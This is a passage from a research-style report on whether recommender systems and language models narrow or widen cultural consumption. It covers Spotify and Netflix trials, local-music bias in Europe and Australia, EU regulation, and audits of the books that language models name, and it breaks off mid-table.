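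Personalization raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.9%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, it lowered individual diversity by 11.5%, measured as the entropy of their listening across 13 categories such as comedy and true crime. Listeners' choices also differed more from one another. Aggregate diversity, measured as how far each listener's mix of categories lies from the average mix, rose by 6.0%.

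The fall in individual diversity was measured only among people who streamed at least one podcast. Personalization raised the number of people who did so by 36%, and these newcomers streamed only about 1.5 podcasts each, so their arrival could have lowered the average entropy even if nobody's taste had narrowed. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed something with or without personalization, and found a similar fall of 11.3%. That estimate depends on a statistical model that identifies those people by age, gender and the age of the account. Those people also streamed slightly fewer podcasts with personalization, which by itself tends to lower entropy.

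Across all 852,937 users, entropy rises by 21%, because someone who streams nothing has an entropy of zero and personalization brought more people to podcasts. Among people who did listen, it narrowed the range of categories they streamed.

| | Retailer, 2013 | Spotify, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What the control group saw | No recommendations | Ten podcasts popular with similar users |
| What the recommender learned from | Product views or purchases | Music listening and demographic details |
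| Individual diversity | No consistent change | Down 11.5% among people who streamed |
| Aggregate diversity | Down | Up 6.0% |

### Why the trials disagree

The control groups probably account for much of the difference. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, a basic collaborative filter concentrated sales compared with no recommendations but spread them out compared with a best-seller list. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw something close to a best-seller list, a chart for people like themselves. Neither trial included both kinds of control group, so the results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

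Holtz and colleagues suggest that the unit of measurement may also matter, because they counted categories while earlier work had counted product sales. But changing the unit does not reverse their result or Lee and Hosanagar's. Holtz and colleagues report in their appendix that personalization lowered the Gini coefficient of streams across the 1,000 most popular podcasts from 0.692 to 0.642, so listening spread out by title as well. Lee and Hosanagar found more concentration by both product and subcategory.

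The algorithms also used different data, which could matter more. At the retailer, every first-time visitor to a product page saw the same recommendations, because the system had no data about them beyond the page they were viewing. Spotify's network could give different suggestions to two people who had never heard a podcast, because it used data on the music they played. Lee and Hosanagar's system also learned from sales in the same shop, which favours products that already sell.

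The products also differ. Subscribers can try a podcast at no extra cost and drop it after five minutes, whereas buying the wrong television can waste a lot of money. People may follow unusual suggestions more readily when a mistake doesn't lose them money, although neither trial tested this.

*Economic corollaries of personalized recommendations* (Molaie and Lee, 2022), a later study from the South Korean university KAIST, compared two recommendation algorithms in a randomized trial in online retail. One used neural collaborative filtering and the other deep content filtering, which learns from the products' characteristics. The trial confirmed that recommenders can either raise or lower aggregate diversity. Individual diversity fell, as it had at Spotify.

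Molaie and Lee's experiment shows that the design of a recommender matters a great deal, and makes it hard to defend any general claim that "algorithms" narrow or widen culture. They conclude that design is the decisive factor, but a trial that compares algorithms can't rule out that the control group or the type of product matters just as much.

### Trials of newer systems

Most large services already have a recommender, so the practical question for them is what happens when it improves. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of such improvements on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers between February and April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix introduced. Netflix did not design any of the changes to promote titles of a particular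 level of popularity.

The improvements moved viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles. Nearly all of the gain went to other titles in the more popular half of the catalogue. Aridor and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the titles' squared shares. It fell by 5.7% for recommendations but only 1.2% for plays. Individual subscribers also played 1.2% more distinct titles.

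Aridor and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the recommender looks for each person's favourite title and defaults to a hit when the match is uncertain. A better algorithm needs fewer past plays to identify a match. Titles of middling popularity gain most, because hits already reach the people who like them, and the least popular titles still have too few plays to learn from and too few potential fans to affect the totals. This explanation is plausible, though the model partly assumes the pattern it is meant to explain.

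All six authors worked for Netflix. The trial compares a good recommender with a slightly better one, so it can't show whether viewing would be more or less concentrated without a recommender. A human gatekeeper chose to license or commission even the least popular titles on Netflix, so they start from a much stronger position than a self-published novel in an online bookshop.

Other designs can bring more views to less popular videos. *Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval* (2026) describes a seven-day trial of a new way to pick the candidates from which a video service makes its final selection. Views rose by 279% for videos that previously had fewer than 5,000, and fell by 2% for those with at least 100,000. Because the two groups started from very different totals, the large gain for obscure videos took little from the popular ones.

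Several music and podcast services have also tested language models. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) reports that Spotify added suggestions from a model called GLIDE to those of its existing podcast recommender. GLIDE is a generative recommender of the kind simulated in RecLoop. In a 21-day randomized trial in English-speaking markets, it supplied about 34% of the recommendations that the test group saw. Streams outside people's usual listening rose by 5.4% per user, and streams from shows new to the listener rose by 14.3%. This is good evidence that such a model can help individuals find something new, but it doesn't show what happened to aggregate diversity, because listeners may all have found the same new shows.

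At YouTube Music, a language model proposes artists and writes a reason for each suggestion. *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports that this system raised a measure of discovery by 8.1% (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 15.2%). To separate the effects of the proposals and the written reasons, the researchers withheld one or both from different groups. Discovery fell most clearly when both were missing and partly recovered when either was present, so the explanations seem to have had their own effect.

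*Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* (Delcluze, Briand and colleagues, 2026) reports that captions written by a language model significantly increased engagement with personalized playlists on Deezer, a French streaming service. The music stayed the same, which makes this a purer test of explanation. Critics and booksellers have long influenced choices by how they describe a work, and here a language model did so for millions of listeners. Whoever writes the descriptions can shift attention between works without changing the ranking.

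The evidence is less encouraging when a language model makes the whole choice. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared collections of films, books and podcasts that people picked for themselves with collections picked for them by generic and personalized AI agents. Delegating the choice made the selections less diverse and less distinctive, meaning closer to what was already popular. The study tested delegated choices outside a commercial service, so it doesn't show what happens when people can ignore a suggestion, as Spotify's listeners could. But it measured a loss of distinctiveness, which the streaming trials did not report.

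### What platform trials miss

A trial on a live service usually splits users who share a culture into test and control groups. Someone in the test group can discover a series and tell a friend in the control group, which makes the two groups more alike and hides part of the effect. Music Lab avoided this by keeping its worlds separate, but its market was artificial and had only 48 songs. If Netflix gave its improved recommender to some countries and kept the old one in others, friends would mostly have the same version, but the countries would differ in many other ways.

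Trials can also weaken the feedback loop that worries critics, in which a recommender learns from choices it has influenced. During the retailer's experiment, the system updated its recommendations every three days from data on the whole site, where 77% of visitors saw no panel. Their independent choices probably weakened any such loop, so the result might understate the concentration that would follow if every customer saw the panel for years. Spotify's suggestions did not change during its trial, so there was no loop to observe.

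*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an accidental demonstration of such a loop. A short-video service showed some users clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed, and temporarily boosted these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and users in the test group remained more active for several weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign had revealed an interest in celebrity videos that the recommender had underestimated. The system learned from the response and kept showing related material.

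The same process could help or harm neglected art. A recommender might learn from a week of prominent placement for Bengali novels in translation that many customers like them, while a week of publicity for a hit might strengthen the hit's position. A trial that ends with the promotion would miss both effects. At Spotify, by contrast, the changes in listening shrank quickly after the personalized row disappeared, which suggests that two weeks of fixed suggestions created few lasting habits. The two trials suggest that an effect lasts longer when the system keeps learning from it.

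Even 60 days is short for cultural change. A reader may take months to finish a long novel and years to develop a taste for a difficult author, and schools and publishers pass judgements from one generation to the next. Companies also choose which experiments to publish, and they have more reason to report a rise in discovery than a fall. Outsiders cannot know how many unfavourable results companies have withheld.

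Artists and publishers also adapt to recommender systems. Holtz and colleagues note that if listeners spread out over many niches, producers may do better with many cheap, specialized works, while a concentrated audience rewards a few expensive ones. Aridor and colleagues expect better recommendations to make moderately popular titles a better investment. A randomized trial on users can't detect either response, because any new works would be available to both the test and control groups.

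## What streaming services and online bookshops show people

Companies run most randomized trials of recommenders, so outside researchers usually work from observational data such as charts, playlists and listening records. This evidence covers more countries and longer periods than the trials. It also bears on whether recommendations favour music and books from some countries over others, a question the trials hardly addressed.

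### European music at home and abroad

In April 2026 the European Commission published a large study of how people find culture online, *Study on the discoverability of diverse European cultural content* (Clarke, Vroonhof and colleagues, 2026). It concentrated on music and books and left out film and television. The researchers reviewed earlier research, held interviews, focus groups and a workshop, surveyed more than 400 consumers across Europe, and analysed charts, playlists and algorithmic recommendations.

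The study distinguishes a work's availability from its discoverability, which is how likely people are to notice it and engage with it. Streaming services offered 184 million tracks in 2023, and nearly 80 million of these got fewer than ten streams.

In the top streaming charts, 24% of songs came from domestic artists, 14% from artists in other EU countries and 62% from artists outside the EU, according to ECSA's *Discoverability of Diverse European Cultural Content in the Digital Environment* (2026), a presentation of the results to composers and songwriters. The non-EU share includes British as well as American artists.

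Charts can't explain these shares. A listener in Lisbon who never plays Polish rap may never have come across any, or may have tried it and disliked it. IMPALA's *NEW EU DISCOVERABILITY STUDY UNDERLINES VALUE OF DIVERSITY* (2026) adds that the study relied heavily on public top charts, so its picture of what people discover below the top charts is very incomplete. IMPALA represents independent record companies, which would gain from rules that favour smaller artists, but its objection is sound because most little-known bands never reach a chart, and chart data therefore can't show whether listeners are finding them.

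Side-Line's *Is Europe’s music being erased on streaming platforms like Spotify?* summarizes the study's most direct evidence about algorithms, a test of a popular streaming service's official recommendation tool. The researchers gave the tool lists of songs and counted the local songs among its suggestions. When a list contained no local artists, the local share of the suggestions stayed close to 0% in every country they analysed. Adding local songs to the list raised that share by amounts that varied by country. In some smaller countries with the same language as a bigger market, the local share of the suggestions stayed well below that of the list.

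Collaborative filtering would produce this pattern. Suppose a listener in Sofia enters ten songs by American and British bands. The people who play those songs live all over the world, and few of them also play Bulgarian music, so software that relies on their listening histories would rarely suggest any. A random draw from a worldwide catalogue would also give a small country a share near zero. The test therefore shows that the tool did not favour local music by default, but not that it penalised local songs. The lack of local suggestions would most affect people who don't yet know any local bands, such as a teenager who has started with international hits.

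Listeners seem to notice part of this. In the survey, 62% felt algorithms helped them discover new music, but only 27% agreed that streaming services helped them discover music in other languages, while 42% disagreed.

Music Equality, a Bulgarian campaign group, cited the study to support its criticism of Spotify, which has 56% of Europe's streaming market. Side-Line reviewed the full report and noted that it does not explicitly attribute every result of the test to Spotify alone.

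### The claim that AI is "killing" Australian music

In a 2025 report for the Australia Institute, a think tank, former Spotify chief economist Will Page found that the number of Australian artists among the 10,000 most streamed in Australia fell by 30% between 2021 and 2024. Page concluded that streaming algorithms were "killing" Australian music, and wrote that they "might recognise language, but they ignore geography".

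The argument is that in some countries, software that recommends songs in a listener's language will also tend to recommend local ones. Someone who plays a few songs in Polish will probably get more songs in Polish, and most of those come from Poland. The software can't use language to pick out local songs for an Australian who plays songs in English, because American and British artists sing in English too. The European test fits this argument, since local music did worst in some of the smaller countries that share a language with a bigger neighbour.

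Figures from New Zealand, another small English-speaking market, fit it too. Massey University's *Spotify Wrapped ghosted NZ music again. Local artists and audiences deserve more* reports that New Zealand music made up 3.8% of the country's streams in the 2025 financial year, down 33.1% since 2021. By contrast, American artists get 69% of Spotify streams in the United States, according to Houghton's *Happy 250 America! US Music Still Dominates at Home, Abroad* (2026). But a country's share of streams depends on everything that influences listening, including how much music the country produces and how well that music suits the listeners.

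For *Is Spotify’s AI ‘killing’ Australian music?*, Malik and Morrow (2026) used the analytics service Chartmetric in February 2025 to collect data on 2.27 million tracks, 12,333 artists and 5,000 Spotify playlists from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand, Ireland and Jamaica. Human editors had put together some of the playlists, and AI had shaped the others.

The AI playlists used a quarter as many different tracks as the editorial ones. In all seven countries they closely resembled American playlists, and the Australian ones were less likely than editors' lists to include diverse or regional music. Both kinds of playlist served the same national audience, so a lack of demand for Australian music is a weaker explanation here than for chart figures.

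The comparison has limits. The ratio of one to four is most informative if the two sets of playlists were about the same size, because a smaller set will usually contain fewer different tracks. Outsiders also can't see every version of a playlist that Spotify adapts to each listener. If a thousand Australians each get a different list, the lists could together contain a wide range of music, even if the public version looks narrow.

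Malik and Morrow found no evidence that AI was "killing" Australian music, but they concluded that algorithms help maintain conditions in which less-established artists struggle to break through. Artists whom Chartmetric classed as legendary, superstar or mainstream made 77% of the American tracks in the sample but only 22% of the Australian ones. A system that favours well-known artists will therefore recommend less Australian music, even if it treats Australian and American newcomers alike.

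To see how large this effect could be, suppose an algorithm ignores nationality and recommends 10% of tracks by established artists but only 1% of the rest. With the shares above, it would recommend about 7.9% of the American tracks and 3.0% of the Australian ones. Australian artists would have good reason to complain, but a rule against discrimination by nationality would not help them, because the algorithm would already comply. Malik and Morrow suggest that Spotify could boost less-established artists instead.

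Their data also come from a single month, so they can't show whether there has been a decline since 2021. The Victorian Music Development Office, which supports the local industry, commissioned and funded the research, and Morrow is affiliated with the group Save Our Arts. Neither connection gave the researchers an obvious motive to play down the problem.

Spotify cites a survey in which 81% of listeners said that Australian music was visible and easy to explore on streaming services, according to Mediaweek's *New data shows Australians are actively finding local music talent*. Critics point to Wrapped, Spotify's yearly summary of each person's favourites. The Point's *Spotify Wrapped is a stitch-up for Australian artists* (2026) says that most people's lists include no Australian artists, as in the previous year. Neither is strong evidence, because listeners can find a category easy to explore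 and still rarely play it, and a short list of favourites leaves out most of what a person hears.

### Why measurements of local bias disagree

Researchers with listening histories can run the algorithms themselves instead of inferring their behaviour from playlists. Lesota, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues did this in *Traces of Globalization in Online Music Consumption Patterns and Results of Recommendation Algorithms* (2022), using data from Last.fm, a website where people keep a record of the music they play. For each user, they compared the local share of the recommended tracks, *R*, with the local share of the user's own listening, *L*. The bias is the average difference over all *M* users:

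Bias = (1/*M*) Σ (*R* − *L*)

Suppose one French listener plays 60% French music and gets recommendations that are 50% French, while another plays 10% and gets 30%. The differences are −10 and +20 percentage points, so the average bias is +5 points. The algorithm favours French music on this measure, although it recommended a smaller share of French music to the first listener than that listener already plays.

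The study tested two collaborative filters. ItemKNN recommends tracks that share listeners with the tracks a person has already played. NeuMF uses a neural network to predict which tracks suit which people. NeuMF recommended less local music than people played, while ItemKNN recommended more in most countries. Both systems learned from the same data, so the choice of algorithm alone could determine whether local music was recommended more or less than people played it.

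Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024), in *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, repeated the test on data from the French streaming service Deezer, where three of the paper's six authors worked. They used the March 2019 listening histories of 10,000 people each from France, Germany and Brazil. The Last.fm data included only 254 people from France, and their tastes were unusual. Their most-played tracks were mostly older songs in English, led by Portishead's "Glory Box". The French rapper Ninho topped the Deezer list, and most of the songs in its top ten were recent and in French.

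With the Last.fm data, Matrosova and colleagues got results similar to the original ones. With the Deezer data and lists of ten tracks, the average bias was positive for both algorithms in all three countries. NeuMF's apparent bias against local music therefore did not recur on Deezer, which has a more ordinary audience than Last.fm.

Other choices could also reverse the result. Matrosova and colleagues trained some versions on listeners from one country instead of all listeners, which changed the size of the bias and sometimes its direction. In one case, NeuMF was biased against local music in lists of 10 to 45 tracks and towards it in lists of 50 to 100. Even the random numbers that training starts with sometimes determined the direction of the bias.

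The hardest problem was deciding which music counts as local. Deezer labels artists by the country where they were mainly active and, separately, by their country of origin. MusicBrainz, a public music encyclopedia, has its own labels. The table shows how much of the same Deezer listening counts as local under each set of labels.

| Source of the label | France | Germany | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
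| Deezer, country of activity | 50% | 40% | 48% |
| Deezer, country of origin | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| MusicBrainz | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Streams that had a label | 75–76% | 60–69% | 36–41% |

The first three rows leave out tracks without a label, which account for most of the listening in Brazil. In Germany, NeuMF was biased against local music when researchers used the country of activity and towards it when they used the country of origin. Labels can also be wrong. The paper's list of popular tracks, which uses labels from MusicBrainz, identifies the Norwegian band a-ha as Dutch. In New Zealand, Massey University complains that Spotify does not seem to count Crowded House or the singer Rosé as New Zealand artists.

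The result for Brazil was more consistent, with the strongest bias towards local music in almost every test on the Deezer data. Matrosova and colleagues suspect this is because many Brazilian users play almost only Brazilian music. That would match the European test, in which the tool suggested local music mainly to people who already listened to it.

### What repeated recommendations could do

A feedback loop could turn a small bias into a large one. Lesota, Geiger and colleagues simulated this in *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops* (2024), using Last.fm data on about 12,000 users and 100,000 tracks. In each of 100 rounds, a recommender suggested ten new tracks to every user, the software added one of them to the user's history, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the longer histories. The software was about two and a half times as likely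 to choose the top suggestion as the tenth.

They tested five collaborative filters and a system that recommended the most popular tracks. The table compares the final recommendations with people's original listening. A change of −50% would mean the local share had halved.

| System | Change in local share | Change in US share |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks | −47.5% | +15.6% |
| NeuMF | −39.7% | +17.0% |
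| MultiVAE | −21.2% | +7.5% |
| BPR | −6.6% | +3.5% |
| LightGCN | −3.5% | +0.5% |
| ItemKNN | +0.4% | +4.8% |

Local music made up about 18% of the original listening, and with NeuMF its share of recommendations fell to about 11%. With LightGCN, neither change was statistically significant. NeuMF was also the least accurate of the five filters at predicting people's listening in the first round, and ItemKNN was by far the most accurate. A service that chose the most accurate filter would therefore have avoided the worst result for local music.

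ItemKNN barely changed the average local share, but it distorted the results for individual countries more than any other filter. For example, the local share of Polish users' histories rose by 28.5%, while the US share of British users' histories rose by 8.4%. A service that checked only the overall average would have missed both changes.

These results give mixed support to Page's argument about language. With BPR, the local share of users' histories fell by 31% in Australia but only 1% in Poland. With NeuMF, it fell more in Poland (47%) than in Australia (34%), and it fell by 67% in Japan. It also fell heavily in Norway and France with BPR, so having its own language did not reliably protect a country's music.

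American music did not always replace local music. The local share often changed significantly in countries where the US share hardly moved. Lesota and colleagues infer that music from other countries gradually replaced local music, and that local music may decline mainly because it starts with a small share.

Like RecLoop's shoppers, the simulated listeners had to accept a recommendation in every round, so the simulation probably exaggerates how fast listening histories would change. It is better evidence about how the algorithms compare than about the future of Finnish or Polish music.

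### How listening on Spotify has changed

Studies of real listening over time suggest that individuals and countries may be moving in different directions. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) used Spotify's own records to study individuals. It placed millions of songs on a kind of map, where songs lie close together if the same people tend to play them. A person whose songs are spread widely over the map counts as having diverse taste. Unlike entropy, this measure accounts for how similar the songs are.

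People who relied more on algorithmic recommendations listened to less diverse music. People whose listening became more diverse over time also moved away from recommendations and towards music they chose themselves. This second finding is stronger evidence than a comparison between different people, because it follows the same listeners. But a new interest in jazz could lead someone both to search more and to hear a wider range of music, even if recommendations had no narrowing effect. In a randomized experiment in the same paper, recommendations worked better for people with narrower tastes, who may therefore rely on them more.

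In *Cultural Divergence in Popular Music* (2021), Bello and Garcia compared charts from Spotify and the download shop iTunes in 39 countries over four years. From 2017 onwards, the charts contained a wider variety of songs, artists and record labels, and national charts became less alike. The change began with the biggest hits and was faster there than lower down the charts.

The charts became less alike, which is the opposite of what we would expect if streaming were simply imposing one worldwide taste. This does not necessarily help every local scene, because a chart can become more distinctive by adding hits from a neighbouring country. It is also weak evidence about the effect of algorithms, since the same trend appeared on iTunes, where people bought songs one by one. The trend is compatible with what Anderson and colleagues found, because people in Brazil and Germany could each listen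 to a narrower range of music while the two countries grew further apart.

### Demand, marketing and market size

Even perfect data on what people play would not show why they play it. If a song appears in many playlists and gets many streams, the playlists may have made it popular, its popularity may have put it in the playlists, or a label's advertising may have caused both. Side-Line, citing the Commission study, reports that a leading position on a major playlist can bring a top song about 14 million extra streams, but songs in such positions often have large promotion budgets too. Labels can also influence recommendations directly. Spotify's Discovery Mode lets them choose songs for extra promotion in return for a lower royalty.

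Market size creates a further difficulty. Suppose 1% of Americans like an American song and 1% of Australians like an Australian one. With populations of roughly 340 million and 27 million, the American song has about 3.4 million fans and the Australian one 270,000. An algorithm that counts plays worldwide will rank the American song far higher, although the two are equally popular at home. One that counts plays within each country would not. It makes little sense to split the gap between market size and the algorithm, because the algorithm determines how much market size matters.

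Researchers also lack data on what people choose when recommendations have not already influenced them. The Deezer data mixed tracks that people had looked for with tracks that the service had suggested, so when Matrosova and colleagues compared recommendations with people's listening, part of that listening had itself been recommended. They also cite research showing that only a minority of users rely mainly on recommendations to choose their music, so even a strong bias in recommendations might have little effect on total listening.

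The 30% fall that Page reported has many possible causes besides algorithms. Australian labels may have released or promoted fewer successful records, or listeners may have turned to older hits or K-pop. A randomized trial in Australia could separate the algorithm's effect from these other causes. Without a trial, researchers could look for a sudden change in local listening after a service changed its algorithm in some countries but not others, if the service disclosed the date of the change.

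The systems also keep changing. Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026) describes Taste Profile, a feature that lets some paying subscribers say what they want to hear next. An Australian could use it to ask for local bands, which wasn't possible with the playlists Malik and Morrow studied in February 2025. No study has yet shown how many people make such requests.

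### Books in online shops

In Europe, algorithms have less influence over books than over music, because about 75% of book sales still take place in physical shops. Clarke and colleagues also found that readers trust word of mouth more than any other way of discovering books. By contrast, 89% of the people they surveyed called streaming services important for discovering music.

EU titles typically make up less than 10% of the most popular books on platforms that serve a global audience. Readers from the rest of the world also use these platforms, so the figure doesn't show how often Europeans choose European books. Domestic books do much better on local platforms and on the national versions of international ones. Books from other EU countries generally have a smaller share, except in some small markets and some that share a language with another country. Missing translations account for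 part of this, because a recommender can't help people read books in a language they don't know.

Readers' preferences also matter. In the survey, 70% of readers said they were very likely to read authors from their own country. Social media communities often strengthen the position of books in English, but online platforms don't worsen every imbalance. Women appear less often than men in best-seller lists but are slightly more visible on digital platforms.

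Few outsiders can see how a large bookshop's recommender works, so researchers usually test standard algorithms on public ratings. Savvina Daniil and colleagues did this in *Hidden Author Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022). They added information about authors to a widely used set of book ratings and found that US citizens had written most of the popular books in it. Common collaborative filters recommended these books more often than readers' own histories warranted.

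The filters had no information about nationality, but they favoured popular books, which were mostly American. Australian musicians can be at a disadvantage for a similar reason, because few of them are established. A bookshop that checked its software only for popularity bias would not learn which countries' authors were disadvantaged by it. But the result depends on who supplied the ratings. With ratings from Dutch or Japanese readers, the same preference for popular books might favour local authors.

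*Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Daniil et al., 2024) examined why similar studies of popularity bias in films, music and books had reached different conclusions. The data, the algorithms and how researchers grouped users all played a part, but much of the disagreement came from how they evaluated the recommendations. Figures for bias in book recommendation therefore need the same caution as those for local music. They describe an algorithm under particular test conditions, while a real bookshop's recommendations also depend on advertising, stock levels and commercial priorities.

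### EU rules for film and television, but not music or books

The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires video-on-demand services to devote at least 30% of their catalogues to European works and to give those works prominence. According to Side-Line's account of the Commission study, no equivalent rules exist for music or books. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act make recommender systems more transparent and give users more control over them, but they don't require platforms to show European works.

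Music Equality wants binding rules on the discoverability of European music, along with audits of algorithms. The study recommends more cautious steps: exploring ways to make European works more prominent, improving data on where works come from, and creating a forum for platforms, artists and governments. It does not call for algorithmic quotas, as Creatives Unite's *Available but invisible* (2026) notes.

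Politicians have taken up the subject but have not yet made a law for music or books. *Assemblée nationale / Directive SMA* (Burnod, 2026) reports that a committee of the French National Assembly voted on 10 June 2026 for two draft resolutions, one on revising the audiovisual directive and one on the definition of a European work. Two weeks later, the research firm Panteia presented the Commission study, which it had led, to EU governments, according to the Council of the European Union's *Discoverability of diverse European cultural content in the digital environment* (2026).

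Copying the audiovisual rules would not do much for music. A 30% catalogue quota matters for a video service that licenses a limited number of films, but large music services already carry most commercial recordings. European songs already make up 38% of the top charts, so even a 30% quota for charts would change little. Prominence rules could do more, but a service could comply by promoting domestic stars who are already popular, which would not help a Portuguese band reach listeners in Poland. To do that, a rule would need to specifically reward music from other EU countries.

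Such a rule would also need reliable labels of origin. The audiovisual directive counts British productions as European works, whereas the study's chart figures put British musicians outside the EU. A regulator would have to choose a definition before measuring compliance. In the Deezer data for Germany, the same algorithm favoured local music under one definition and disadvantaged it under another.

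## Audits of the books and authors that language models recommend

An audit is a controlled test in which outsiders query a language model as often as they like, change one word of the request at a time, and count the titles it returns. Such tests are harder to run on a streaming service's recommender, which outsiders can rarely query directly.

### Which books four models named

Toro Isaza and Kopp audited GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and two of Meta's Llama models, one large and one small. They asked for 5 to 100 books at a time, in wordings that ranged from "name" to a request for the "best". Some prompts asked only for books from a certain period, such as after 2015. Each prompt either left the books undescribed or called them "fiction", "classic", "literary canon", "Western literary canon" or "global literary canon". They set the temperature to zero, so each model gave its most likely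 answer.

The models returned 30,302 author-title pairs, but only 2,238 different titles by about 1,350 authors. Half of the titles came up no more than twice, but a few came up so often that the average was 13.5 times. All four models returned *Pride and Prejudice* more often than any other title.

| Title | Times named |
|---|---|
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 652 |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 489 |
| *To Kill a Mockingbird* | 443 |
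| *1984* | 418 |
| *Don Quixote* | 391 |
| *Jane Eyre* | 371 |
| *The Odyssey* | 357 |
| *Wuthering Heights* | 353 |
| *One Hundred Years of Solitude* | 336 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 322 |

These ten books make up less than 0.5% of the titles but almost 14% of the answers. Women wrote four of them.

Of the authors, 52% were American and 20% British, and no other country reached 5%. These percentages count each author once, regardless of how often the models named them. A count of mentions would probably give a lower American share, because works by American authors came up 6.85 times on average, compared with 15.6 for English authors and 35.6 for Colombians, of whom there were only three, including Gabriel García Márquez. The models named many Americans a few times each and repeatedly named a small number of classics from other countries.

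Asking for a "global" canon changed the results little. The share of authors with at least one nationality from outside the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia was 12% for the "Western literary canon", 14% for the "literary canon" and 20% for the "global literary canon". Without "Western" or "global" in the prompt, the models therefore gave something close to the Western canon. Even with "global" in the prompt, American and British authors made up more than 60% of the total. *One Hundred Years of Solitude* and the *Epic of Gilgamesh* were the two titles from outside Europe and the United States among the ten most frequent for the "global" canon. "Global" also produced the fewest different titles of the six descriptions, 786 compared with 899 for "Western".

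Leaving out the description produced the most variety, with 1,027 titles. Popular novels such as *The Lord of the Rings* then reached the top ten, although half of that list still came from the Western canon.

### How the verdict depends on the baseline

Whether these results count as biased depends on the baseline distribution a researcher compares them with. Toro Isaza and Kopp discuss several baselines, including the number of ISBNs (codes that identify editions of books) that publishers in each country register, the population, and two lists by human critics. One list comes from *To Reclaim a Legacy*, a 1984 report by William Bennett, then head of the US National Endowment for the Humanities, and the other comes from Harold Bloom's *The Western Canon*.

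The table shows each group's share of the models' output divided by its share of the baseline. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal, and a higher ratio means the group makes up more of the output than of the baseline.

| Group | Share of models' authors | Baseline | Share of baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 52% | ISBN registrations | 52% | 1.0 |
| Americans | 52% | Bloom's list | 4% | 14 |
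| British | 20% | ISBN registrations | 3% | 6.7 |
| British | 20% | Bloom's list | 38% | 0.5 |
| Women | 41% | Bennett's list | 5% | 7.8 |
| Women | 41% | Bloom's list | 15% | 2.7 |
| Women | 41% | World population | 49.6% | 0.8 |
| White authors, among Americans | 77% | US population | 58% | 1.3 |
| White authors, among Americans | 77% | Authors published in the US in 2018 | 89% | 0.9 |

The figures for the critics Bennett and Bloom come from counting the names on their lists, because the paper's text appears to swap their percentages. Bennett's 38 entries include documents such as the US Constitution and only two women, Jane Austen and George Eliot. Bloom's 26 writers include four women.

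Compared with world publishing, the models named the expected share of American authors and far too many British ones. Ten of the writers on Bloom's list are British and only one, Emily Dickinson, is American, so by that standard the models named far too many Americans and too few British authors. Toro Isaza and Kopp conclude that the nationalities in the models' answers align with the narrower human canons, but this is true only of the West as a whole, not of individual countries.

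The match between the American share of authors and the American share of publishing may also be a coincidence. ISBN registrations cover textbooks and manuals as well as novels, and they record the publisher's country rather than the author's. They also describe recent publishing, whereas the models' lists go back to Homer. The finding about women has a similar problem. Women made up only about 10% of published authors until 1900, so a fair comparison would measure *Jane Eyre* and a novel from 2016 each against its own period.

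The strictest baseline would give every group an equal share. Each of the 79 nationalities in the data would get about 1.3%, so the United States and Barbados would have the same share. Few readers would want a list like that. Population is a better baseline for asking whose stories reach the public, and existing canons are better for asking whether AI worsens an inherited imbalance. The models recommended a much higher proportion of women than Bennett and Bloom did, but still a lower proportion than in the population.

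The result for "global" prompts is the audit's strongest evidence of a skew, because it doesn't depend on any of these choices. The user's request sets the standard, and a list that is more than 60% American and British doesn't meet a request for a global canon.

### Where the skew comes from

Toro Isaza and Kopp suspect that the English text used in training discusses a small range of authors at great length. *Speak, Memory*, a 2023 paper by Kent Chang and colleagues, offers some support for this. It tested which novels ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorized by removing a character's name from short passages and asking the model to fill it in. The passages contained no other names, so a reader who didn't know the book could hardly ever guess correctly.

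GPT-4 did best on books out of copyright in the United States, and on science fiction and fantasy. It did less well on horror, thrillers and best-sellers, and worst on books by Black authors and on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. Chang and colleagues linked how well a model had memorized a book to how often passages from it appear on the web. A Nigerian novel could therefore be at a disadvantage even if it is written in English.

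This evidence concerns text memorized by models from 2023, whereas a model can recommend a book even if its training text included only reviews of it. Tuning on human preferences could also strengthen or weaken the skew. Toro Isaza and Kopp could not separate the effects of training text and tuning, because the companies do not publish enough about either.

### What ChatGPT recommends when it knows a reader's history

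Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make recommendations from records of real people's past choices. The records came from Facebook for books, Last.fm for music and MovieLens, a research website, for films. For each person, they held back a fifth of the choices, gave the model the rest and asked for 50 recommendations. They then checked whether the first ten included any of the choices they had held back.

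The table compares GPT-4 with RP3β, the most accurate collaborative filter in the test, and with a list of the most popular items. Average popularity is the mean number of people in the data who had chosen each recommended item.

| | Books | Music | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items available | 2,234 | 1,507 | 1,862 |
| Items recommended to anyone, GPT-4 | 1,004 | 944 | 553 |
| Items recommended to anyone, RP3β | 1,888 | 831 | 744 |
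| Items recommended to anyone, most popular | 17 | 27 | 40 |
| Average popularity, GPT-4 | 40 | 102 | 96 |
| Average popularity, RP3β | 44 | 153 | 100 |
| Average popularity, most popular | 138 | 348 | 182 |

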